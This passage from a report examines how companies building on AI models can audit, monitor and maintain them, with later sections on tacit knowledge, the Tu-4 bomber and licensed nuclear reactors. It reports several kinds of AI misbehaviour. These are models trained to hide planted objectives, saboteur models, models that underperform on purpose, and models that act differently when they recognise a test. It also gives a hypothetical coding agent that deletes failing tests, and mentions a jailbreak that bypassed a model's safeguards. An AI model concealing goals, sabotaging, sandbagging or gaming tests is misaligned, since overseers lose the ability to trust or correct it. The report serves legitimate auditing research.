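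Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that repeating the game with people is difficult because auditors can't play again once they know the answer, and finding enough experts for a meaningful sample is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play instead. A single agent discovered the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded in 42 percent. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which try to turn a model's internal activity into concepts that people can read. An ordinary customer of a hosted model has access to neither. Anthropic tested its agents on the same game it used to develop them, so the success rates may be too high.

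Sheshadri and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and reached a different conclusion about the value of internal access. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results.

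| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Many varied prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer had to begin with | 51.6 |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools only sent inputs to the model and read its outputs. Tools that used the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, the investigator succeeded in 22.2 percent of attempts, averaged across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

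These results weaken the case that a tester needs the weights. However, the best tools bypass the normal chat format or write part of the model's reply for it, and many hosted services don't allow that. A company with downloaded weights can do both freely, so holding the weights may help even a tester who never examines the model's internals. None of the tools searched the training data, although doing so had been very useful in the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

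One of the planted behaviours resembles the rare trigger problem. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when it made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, a clue that random testing might have taken years to produce. On the two versions with weaker training against confession, the investigator then identified the behaviour in 15 and 14 of 16 attempts.

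Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 automated test conversations per audit, correctly classified all five models within two hours. Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. A builder that reads only an overall safety score could miss sabotage for the same reason.

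The auditor in this game knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide it. A builder testing an unfamiliar model does not know what fault to look for. In a separate game by Taylor and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### What different kinds of access add

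*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an auditor might have. The paper is about external auditors, but its categories also fit downstream developers, as the table shows.

| Kind of access | What the tester can do | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Any customer of a hosted model |
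| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as token probabilities | Customers whose provider reveals it |
| White-box | Examine and change all the parameters | Builders on open-weight models, and thieves |
| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documentation and internal test results | The upstream developer, and perhaps a close partner |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Finding no fault in a finite number of queries does not prove that the model has none. When testers do find a fault, queries reveal little about its cause. Their main remedy is to train the model on the examples that failed, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

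A tester who has the weights can calculate how changing each part of an input would affect the probability of a harmful answer, and use this to choose the next change. This search can find a string of apparent nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to type but that defeats the model's safety training. The tester can also fine-tune a copy to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, perhaps by changing its answers when they reveal their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against this fault than any number of fair-looking answers. In practice it is easier to show that a model represents something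 than that it doesn't, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

A builder can't tell from the weights alone where to look for problems. If the upstream developer used an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers, an auditor who knew this could test for that group's biases. An auditor who had the developer's internal test results could focus on what the developer hadn't tested. A builder that has downloaded an open-weight model usually has neither. It can search efficiently for inputs that lead to a harmful answer, but first it has to define "harmful". In one of Anthropic's automated audits, the clue was that the model recommended bottled water too often, which few testers would have thought to include in the definition.

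*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box testing. It argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is useful to a company deciding whether to launch a customer-service assistant, which needs to know how the whole product, including the filters around the model, responds to customers. A weakness that only a gradient search can find may matter less to that company.

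*AuditBench* suggests that access to a model's weights helps testers less than Casper and colleagues expected, at least when the tester is an AI agent looking for a planted habit. Their argument for access to training data and documentation has held up better, since searching the data was one of the main ways testers succeeded in the original auditing game. This puts builders on open-weight models at a disadvantage, because they usually have the weights but not the training data.

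### Political terms and insecure code

Outsiders have found serious faults in models just by querying them. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant political terms in a prompt affected the security of DeepSeek-R1's code. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers, and another language model rated the code's security.

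R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added terms, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is about 43 percent. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

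The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. The answers came from only 50 tasks, so they were not fully independent, and CrowdStrike chose a striking example from a long list. The rating model could also be wrong, although it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of the 85 answers a person checked. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from concern about insecure code, but it published its method and most of its wording, so others could repeat the test.

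CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code for certain groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which would be an example of emergent misalignment. DeepSeek could investigate this with its training records, but outsiders can only speculate. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller Llama model distilled from R1 and found that its biases were often more extreme, so a builder could have the same problem without using R1 itself.

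Outside testing could find this fault because CrowdStrike already suspected that political terms might matter. A tester with the same suspicion would need about 400 independent answers for each of two descriptions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent. Many companies could afford that. A company without the suspicion could run a standard coding benchmark of any size and never see the problem, because the prompts wouldn't mention Tibet.

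### Models that recognise tests

Queries show how a system behaves in practice only if the model treats a test like ordinary use, and that assumption is becoming less safe. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Twenty-four models did better than chance. Several seemed to recognise the format of a test more than its purpose. When the researchers separated the two, one Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

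Newer and larger models appear to be better at detecting safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from having almost none of this ability to nearly matching American models within a few months.

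Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. In November 2026, peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

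Anthropic studied the same problem in Opus 4.6 with a check that customers of a hosted model can't run, because it requires internal access. The system card, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse. Anthropic therefore considered it possible that the model was somewhat easier to misuse in practice than its tests indicated. It also suggested that thinking about tests may be part of how the model spots suspicious requests, in which case real misuse would set off the same caution.

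If a model always behaved well when it recognised a test, those tests would provide no information about its behaviour in use. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises. Only n(1 − r) tests would then count, and the rule of three would become

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

With 3,000 clean tests and r equal to 0.8, the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. But a tester doesn't know r. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

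The correction can also go the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen checked whether six models respected warnings, both in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned much more often there that they were being tested.

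The failures seem to have come from models misidentifying what was being tested. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, possibly because it treated the warning itself as an attack. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

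Nayan and colleagues also found that the effect depends on what the model is told. On average, their models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests in the original wording, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. They describe test scores as an optimistic picture of safety in use, but these averages don't fit that description well. The more defensible conclusion is that a test score can be wrong in either direction, so a builder can't correct it with a fixed safety margin.

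### What the builder knows about its own product

Downstream developers can more easily make their tests realistic than outside auditors can, because they already have the instructions, tool definitions and code from their own deployments, which an auditor has to ask for. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor these resources from real deployments. Its score for how well its test conversations passed as real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly, however, so more realistic tests won't always give a different result.

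The builder also knows who its users are and what they ask for. A software company in Taiwan might well mention Taiwan, one of the terms CrowdStrike tried, in its standing instructions. If the company tested its finished product instead of the bare model, its results would include any effect of that term, even if nobody suspected one. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant thoroughly in the environment where it will work, because general benchmarks are not enough.

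This kind of testing can reveal faults that the upstream developer never considered, because the developer has to prepare for millions of uses and can't study each one as closely.

A builder can also make testing easier by limiting what its product does. If a product only reads invoices and extracts five fields from each, the company can collect several thousand real invoices and check every field against the correct answer. These tests closely resemble real use, failures are easy to recognise, and 3/n is a meaningful bound for ordinary invoices. The bound is of little use for predicting how the product will handle an invoice that an attacker has written to contain hidden instructions. A general-purpose assistant like Siri benefits much less from this approach because its users can ask about anything.

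Knowing its customers helps a builder most if it tests carefully, but some of the builders whom Gao and colleagues interviewed tried only a few random questions. Even a careful builder mostly learns about the faults that its own users are likely to meet. That knowledge would give it little reason to look for something like Mythos 5.1's rare lapses with helper agents, which Anthropic found by monitoring far more use than most builders will ever have.

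## Faults and changes after release

Some faults come to light only after many people have used a model, and what happens next depends largely on who holds the weights. For example, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet or the Uyghurs. R1 has existed in three forms, because DeepSeek hosted it, published its weights, and distilled it by training smaller models on its answers. The table shows what happens to a fault of this kind in each form, assuming that an outside company made the distilled copy without permission.

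| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can notice it | The provider, from all customers' use; builders and researchers, from their own tests | Anyone who runs the weights; the designer doesn't see how others use them | The copier and its users |
| Who is told | The provider; builders, if the provider announces it | Whoever reads a public notice | Perhaps nobody outside the copier's company |
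| Who can correct it | The provider; a builder can add its own filters | Each builder, for its own copy; the designer can publish a new version | The copier |
| Whether users get the correction | Yes, as soon as the provider changes its servers | Only if their builder installs it | Only if the copier makes one |

A hosted model's provider has the best chance of noticing a rare fault because it handles the most requests. If a fault appears in 1 request in 100,000, a provider that handles 10 million requests a day will see about 100 cases daily. A builder that sends 2,000 requests a day will wait 50 days on average for one. But someone still has to recognise the fault, which can be hard with faults such as insecure code, because it usually looks like any other code.

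### Correcting a model for everyone at once

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Because requests to Fable 5 pass through Anthropic's safeguards, the company could protect every product built on the model without builders having to install an update or know about the fault. Builders benefit from depending on the developer in this way, especially those who test least.

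The correction also affected products that had nothing wrong with them, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. A coding product might therefore get some of its answers from a weaker model that its builder had never tested for the job.

The gain in safety was probably small in this case. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company has an interest in calling the fault minor, but if its results are right, an attacker could have switched to a model that Anthropic's classifier does not cover.

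Customers were among the last to hear about the problem. The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on June 12, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to watch for reports of them around the clock. It has not made the same notification promise to the companies that build on its models.

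### Losing access

Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, though Anthropic gave no fixed date for customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. The model had been out for only three days when the suspension began, and Anthropic's other models remained available, so few builders can have been badly affected. A similar order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

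A provider can also end access for reasons unrelated to a fault. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It pointed out that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated them. OpenAI and Musk had also been fighting in court, so compliance may not have been the only reason for the decision.

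Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could have kept using those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

OpenAI ultimately let Cursor keep access to its models. It extended the deadline when November 12 arrived and announced a new agreement on December 2, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok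 Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice, other suppliers, and an owner with the resources to negotiate. A small company on standard terms with a single supplier would be in a much weaker position. The main safety problem with a forced switch is that the builder's test results no longer apply. In Anthropic's browsing tests without added safeguards, for example, prompt injection succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. A builder with only a week to switch models might not discover such a difference in time.

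### Changes the builder cannot see

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek's customers accessed R1 through the name "deepseek-reasoner", which pointed to an updated R1 from May 2025 and to a different model, V3.1, from August. DeepSeek announced the changes, but products using the name switched automatically, even if their builders hadn't read the announcements. By the time CrowdStrike published its findings on R1 in November, the name no longer pointed to R1, and customers would have had to test the newer model to know whether it had the same fault.

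In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming tasks. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability, but a product that ran the answers directly would still have stopped working.

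Many providers now offer dated model versions, whose parameters should stay fixed until the provider retires them. The provider can still change the external safeguards at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier, and a dated version doesn't guarantee which machine or configuration handles a request. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that it had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic took weeks to find the cause after users began complaining, partly because its own tests did not show the decline clearly.

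Builders who use an open-weight model through a hosting service may also get a model that behaves differently from the published one. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights, and eleven gave detectably different answers. A host might have compressed the model to save money or changed its settings, and a customer who trusted the model's name would have no reason to check.

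The clearest recent case of a hidden change was deliberate. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and the next day *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model weakened its answers to some requests about developing frontier AI. Users saw a notice when a less powerful model would answer a restricted request about cybersecurity or biology, but they saw none for requests about AI development. Anthropic had described the practice in the model's 319-page system card, so builders could know that it existed. But an engineer who got poor advice about training a model couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had made a mistake or given a deliberately weakened answer.

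Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The effect was concentrated among people doing one kind of work, some of them safety researchers. After strong criticism, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms. Goldman also mentions complaints earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse. Those complaints are weaker evidence, since users can mistake ordinary variation for a hidden change.

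A builder can look for changes by running the same tests regularly, though small changes are easy to miss. Suppose a builder runs 400 test cases every week and 90 percent normally pass. If a change lowers the true pass rate to 85 percent, a standard comparison of two weeks' totals would detect it only about 57 percent of the time. Comparing the results case by case would usually detect it more often. However, a test set of customer-service questions, no matter how large, would not have revealed Fable 5's limits on AI development.

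### Reasoning that providers hide

Builders can also lose access to a model's full reasoning. OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of its models' reasoning since it released o1 in September 2024. According to Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, Anthropic now does the same by default, to make its transcripts less useful for training rival models. In February, Anthropic described one technique in which copiers asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

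When OpenAI introduced o1, it hid the model's reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly for safety. Its safety argument was that a provider that shows the reasoning to customers will want to train it to be polite and follow company policy, after which it may no longer reveal what the model intends. A provider that keeps the reasoning private can monitor it without training it this way. The argument is sensible, but hiding the reasoning prevents builders from monitoring it themselves.

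Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. The builder's log shows the deletion but not the reason. The full reasoning might describe the test as out of date, or it might describe a plan to delete the test so the rest would pass, because the agent could not fix the program. A summary such as "cleaned up the test suite" fits both. An automatic monitor that would catch 90 percent of bad intentions in the full reasoning will catch only about 45 percent if it reads summaries and half of them leave out the revealing passage.

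The loss is smaller if the reasoning was already unreliable, as it may have been in the Claude models whose chains of thought Anthropic accidentally exposed to scoring. Builders can still check what an agent does, which is the better safeguard for many products. The provider can also look for signs of trouble in the full reasoning, but it doesn't know each product's rules, such as whether an agent may delete tests. A builder that runs an open-weight reasoning model on its own computers can read everything the model writes, so in this respect it can monitor its product better than a customer of OpenAI.

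### Kimi requests answered by Claude

A builder may not know whose model is answering. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had relayed requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude and shown them the answers as Kimi's own. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look much like ordinary use. Anthropic made a similar allegation about DeepSeek.

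Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis", but it said this before Anthropic published the claim about relayed requests. The evidence for that claim comes from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't easily check it.

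NDTV Profit writes that Moonshot diverted the requests without telling users. But Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that a third party would receive their requests, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026). One customer was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained several companies' internal code and working access credentials. This engineer seems unlikely to have known that the material was going to an American company.

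If the allegation is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have partly tested Claude. A builder that downloaded Kimi's weights because its careful refusals were impressive might find that some of those refusals had come from Claude. The online product could also change suddenly when Anthropic closed the accounts, and Moonshot's customers would not know why. While the arrangement lasted, they would have received some of Anthropic's corrections without knowing it.

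### Copies that nobody can recall

Downloaded weights run without contact with the company that designed them, so the company cannot switch them off or put a new classifier in front of them. It usually doesn't know who has them. It can remove the original download, but existing copies remain. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, the company got some of the links removed, but people kept sharing the files.

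The designer can publish a corrected version instead. DeepSeek could retrain R1 to write secure code for the affected groups and post the new weights. A builder would then have to hear about the new version, download it, repeat its own fine-tuning, test the result and send it to its users. Perplexity's R1 1776 started as a copy of the original R1, so a corrected R1 would not change it unless Perplexity repeated its training on the new weights. If half of all builders saw the notice, half of those acted on it, and 90 percent of their users installed the update, fewer than a quarter of users would get the correction. These figures are invented, and the real ones could easily be lower.

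A builder with good engineers doesn't have to wait for the designer to fix a fault. It could read CrowdStrike's findings and, the same day, scan all the code R1 writes for vulnerabilities or remove irrelevant political terms from prompts. Its copy will also never change without its knowledge, and no provider or government order can take the model away overnight. But a builder without good engineers may keep running the faulty version for years.

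Correcting a teacher model does not change a student already trained on its answers. The student's developer could collect new answers from the corrected teacher and retrain it, but this would not copy a correction like Fable 5's, which is in a separate classifier.

A fault reported in a teacher model may or may not carry over to the copier's student model. The Llama model distilled from R1 shared R1's biases, but a student trained only on R1's maths answers might not have. The copier has to test its student for the fault, which it can do only after hearing about it.

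A licensed partner such as Apple can ask for such warnings in its contract. An unlicensed copier can read public announcements, but the upstream developer has no reason to warn it privately and may not know it exists. Companies that build on the copy are worse off, because if the copier hides where its model came from, they won't realise that a warning about Claude might concern them. If one of them discovers a fault that came from Claude, it will report the fault to the copier, who can hardly pass the report on to Anthropic. Unless a law requires someone to report the incident, Anthropic and its own customers may never hear of it.

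## Licensing, copying and learning to design in other industries

A company that copies a model without permission has to find out for itself how the copy fails. Engineers in older industries have faced similar problems when working from captured machines or under generous licences, and a few went on to produce their own designs. Their experience gives some idea of how much a licence helps and how much depends on the organisation that receives it.

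### What papers and drawings leave out

Skilled people use much knowledge that they have not written down, which scholars call tacit knowledge. Collins (2001) credits the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi. One of the best-known examples comes from Harry Collins's own earlier work as a sociologist of science. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

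*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) treats the TEA laser as a good case for studying how a skill spreads. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later at five in North America that had helped the technique reach Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or from someone who had moved from one.

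Some of this was due to secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that published work is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered little, so visitors who did not know what mattered could not ask about it.

But the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers either. One researcher had four conflicting theories of how they worked. Another laboratory's laser turned out to depend on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant until an experienced visitor noticed it. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail,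 and both lasers worked. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up without learning why.

Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order* adds that no scientist succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself. App makers who ask Apple about a fault that began in Gemini may be in a similar position.

The study was small, and these physicists wanted a laser that worked, which is easier to build than a product that rarely fails. Better documents might also have helped. One later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. The laboratories that sold patent rights gave their licensees engineers' drawings and continuing advice, so a licence could provide much more than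 the published papers did.

The economist Sanjaya Lall studied how firms in developing countries learn to use imported technology. In UNCTAD's *Investment and Technology Policies for Competitiveness* (2003), he distinguishes know-how, the ability to operate a technology, from know-why, an understanding of its principles. A firm needs know-how to run a factory but may never acquire know-why, which takes longer, costs more and requires a deliberate decision to invest. Lall describes four levels of ability: running a technology efficiently, expanding or duplicating it, adapting it, and creating something new.

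Fine-tuning doesn't fit this scheme well. Lall places adaptation near the top, after years of practice, but a beginner can adapt a language model in an afternoon. The beginner may change the product considerably without learning much about how the original worked.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially depends largely on what the firm already knows. The same information can therefore be valuable to one firm and nearly worthless to another. They call this ability absorptive capacity, and argue that firms acquire much of it as a by-product of their own research. In an experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal. Hiring one expert may not be enough, because that person's colleagues need some background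 to understand what the expert tells them.

On this view, Anthropic's admission that it had accidentally exposed chains of thought to scoring would be most useful to a builder whose staff had run reinforcement learning themselves. But Cohen and Levinthal were writing about innovation, and a firm might be very good at turning other people's research into products and still be bad at noticing hazards.

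Basant and Chandra (1996), in *Conceptualizing Strategies for Technology Development*, write that licensing contracts in Indian industry often did not provide adequate knowledge about the licensed product. *Contracting for tacit knowledge* argues that a contract can still transfer know-how if the seller bundles it with other inputs, such as equipment, because the buyer can enforce the delivery of a machine more easily than the delivery of good advice. Its Indian data suggest that such packages may make the transfer more efficient.

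Close support does not necessarily lead to more learning. According to United Nations University's *India's technological capability*, Indian firms that licensed foreign technology did more to absorb and adapt it, and did more research of their own, than firms that received it through foreign investment. United Nations University's *Firm-level technological capabilities (FTC)* offers a likely reason when it describes foreign investment as an efficient way to transfer the results of innovation rather than the process. A firm whose foreign owner solves the hard problems has less need to learn to solve them itself. Firms can also make a product for years without learning why its design works. As late as 2004, a government committee quoted in *Transfer of Defence Technology* (2017) was urging India's arms industry to go beyond replacing imported parts and learn more about design.

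### The Tu-4

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The following year Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third as a reference. They had no licence and no help from Boeing, the B-29's designer. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850 of them.

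They reproduced the airframe closely, but even that required some redesign. Boeing specified sheet metal in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills worked in millimetres. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.5875 mm. Suppose a factory could get only 1.5 mm or 2 mm sheet. The thinner sheet saves some weight, but the load at which a flat panel buckles is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so the new panel would buckle at

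(1.5 / 1.5875)³ ≈ 0.84

of the original load. The thicker sheet is much stronger but 26 percent heavier. To choose between them, an engineer has to know how much load the panel must carry, and measuring the panel does not reveal that. The Soviet engineers therefore had to repeat much of the stress analysis themselves. The finished aircraft weighed only about 1 percent more than the original, though they had to accept lower strength margins to avoid further redesign.

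The Soviet engineers gave the Tu-4, their copy of the B-29, Soviet cannon and a Soviet engine, the ASh-73. The two aircraft's engines were related because the Soviet Union had licensed an earlier American engine in the 1930s. These substitutions changed the aircraft's failure modes. The B-29's engine was notorious for overheating and catching fire, and a fire had brought down one of the prototypes in 1943. The Soviet engineers avoided some of that engine's faults but had to deal with those of their own engine and propellers, for which Boeing's records would have been little help.

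Popular accounts claim that the engineers copied a repair patch and a hole drilled by mistake. These stories are poorly documented, but an engineer who does not know why a feature is there, and has orders not to change the design, does have good reason to keep it.

Soviet suppliers learned to make new alloys, electrical equipment and remotely controlled gun turrets for the Tu-4. Tupolev's bureau turned the bomber into an airliner and then designed larger bombers, including the Tu-95, which Russia still flies. But Tupolev had been designing large bombers since the 1920s, and before the war Soviet factories had converted a licensed American airliner, the DC-3, to metric measurements and Soviet engines. The Tu-4 is therefore strong evidence that an experienced organisation can learn to design from an unlicensed copy, but weak evidence that a company with no designers could do the same.

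### Reactors in France and South Korea

France and South Korea both began their main nuclear programmes with American reactors and later developed national designs. In 1958, French and Belgian industrial groups founded Framatome with the American company Westinghouse to build Westinghouse's pressurised water reactor under licence. The licence gave Framatome drawings, calculation methods and access to Westinghouse's experience. France's own Atomic Energy Commission had also designed gas-cooled power reactors, and it had a prototype submarine reactor running by 1964. French engineers therefore already knew a good deal about reactors when the government chose the American type for a large building programme.

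South Korea bought its first power reactor, Kori 1, from Westinghouse as a finished plant, so Korean engineers had little part in the design. Under its 1987 contracts for two reactors at Yonggwang, now called Hanbit, the American company Combustion Engineering agreed to supply design documents and computer codes and to train Korean engineers. The Korean engineers also worked on the design alongside the company's staff.

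| Reactor | Connected to the grid | Origin of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Fessenheim 1, France | 1977 | Westinghouse design that Framatome built under licence |
| Chooz B1, France | 1996 | French N4 design |
| Kori 1, South Korea | 1977 | Westinghouse |
| Hanbit 3, South Korea | 1994 | Combustion Engineering design, with Korean engineers taking part |
| Hanul 3, South Korea | 1998 | Korean standard design developed from Hanbit 3 |
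| Saeul 1, South Korea | 2016 | APR1400, a larger Korean design |
| Shin-Hanul 1, South Korea | 2022 | APR1400 with Korean coolant pumps and control system |

France took 38 years to go from founding Framatome to its first N4 reactor. Korea took only 11 years from the 1987 contracts to its first standard reactor, but another 24 to replace the foreign coolant pumps and control system. It also had to develop its own computer codes for designing the reactor core. Engineers can calculate an answer with a licensed foreign code without understanding the assumptions behind it, but they need that understanding to write and test their own.

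Both countries did a lot of work that a contract could not replace. France's state electricity company, EDF, ordered reactors in long series, including 34 of about 900 megawatts, and ran them itself, so a fault at one plant could prompt checks at dozens of similar ones. Korea already operated research reactors and made nuclear fuel, and its government paid for decades of further work. Belgium and Spain also bought American reactors but did not go on to build national power reactors, which shows that a licence alone is not enough to develop design ability.

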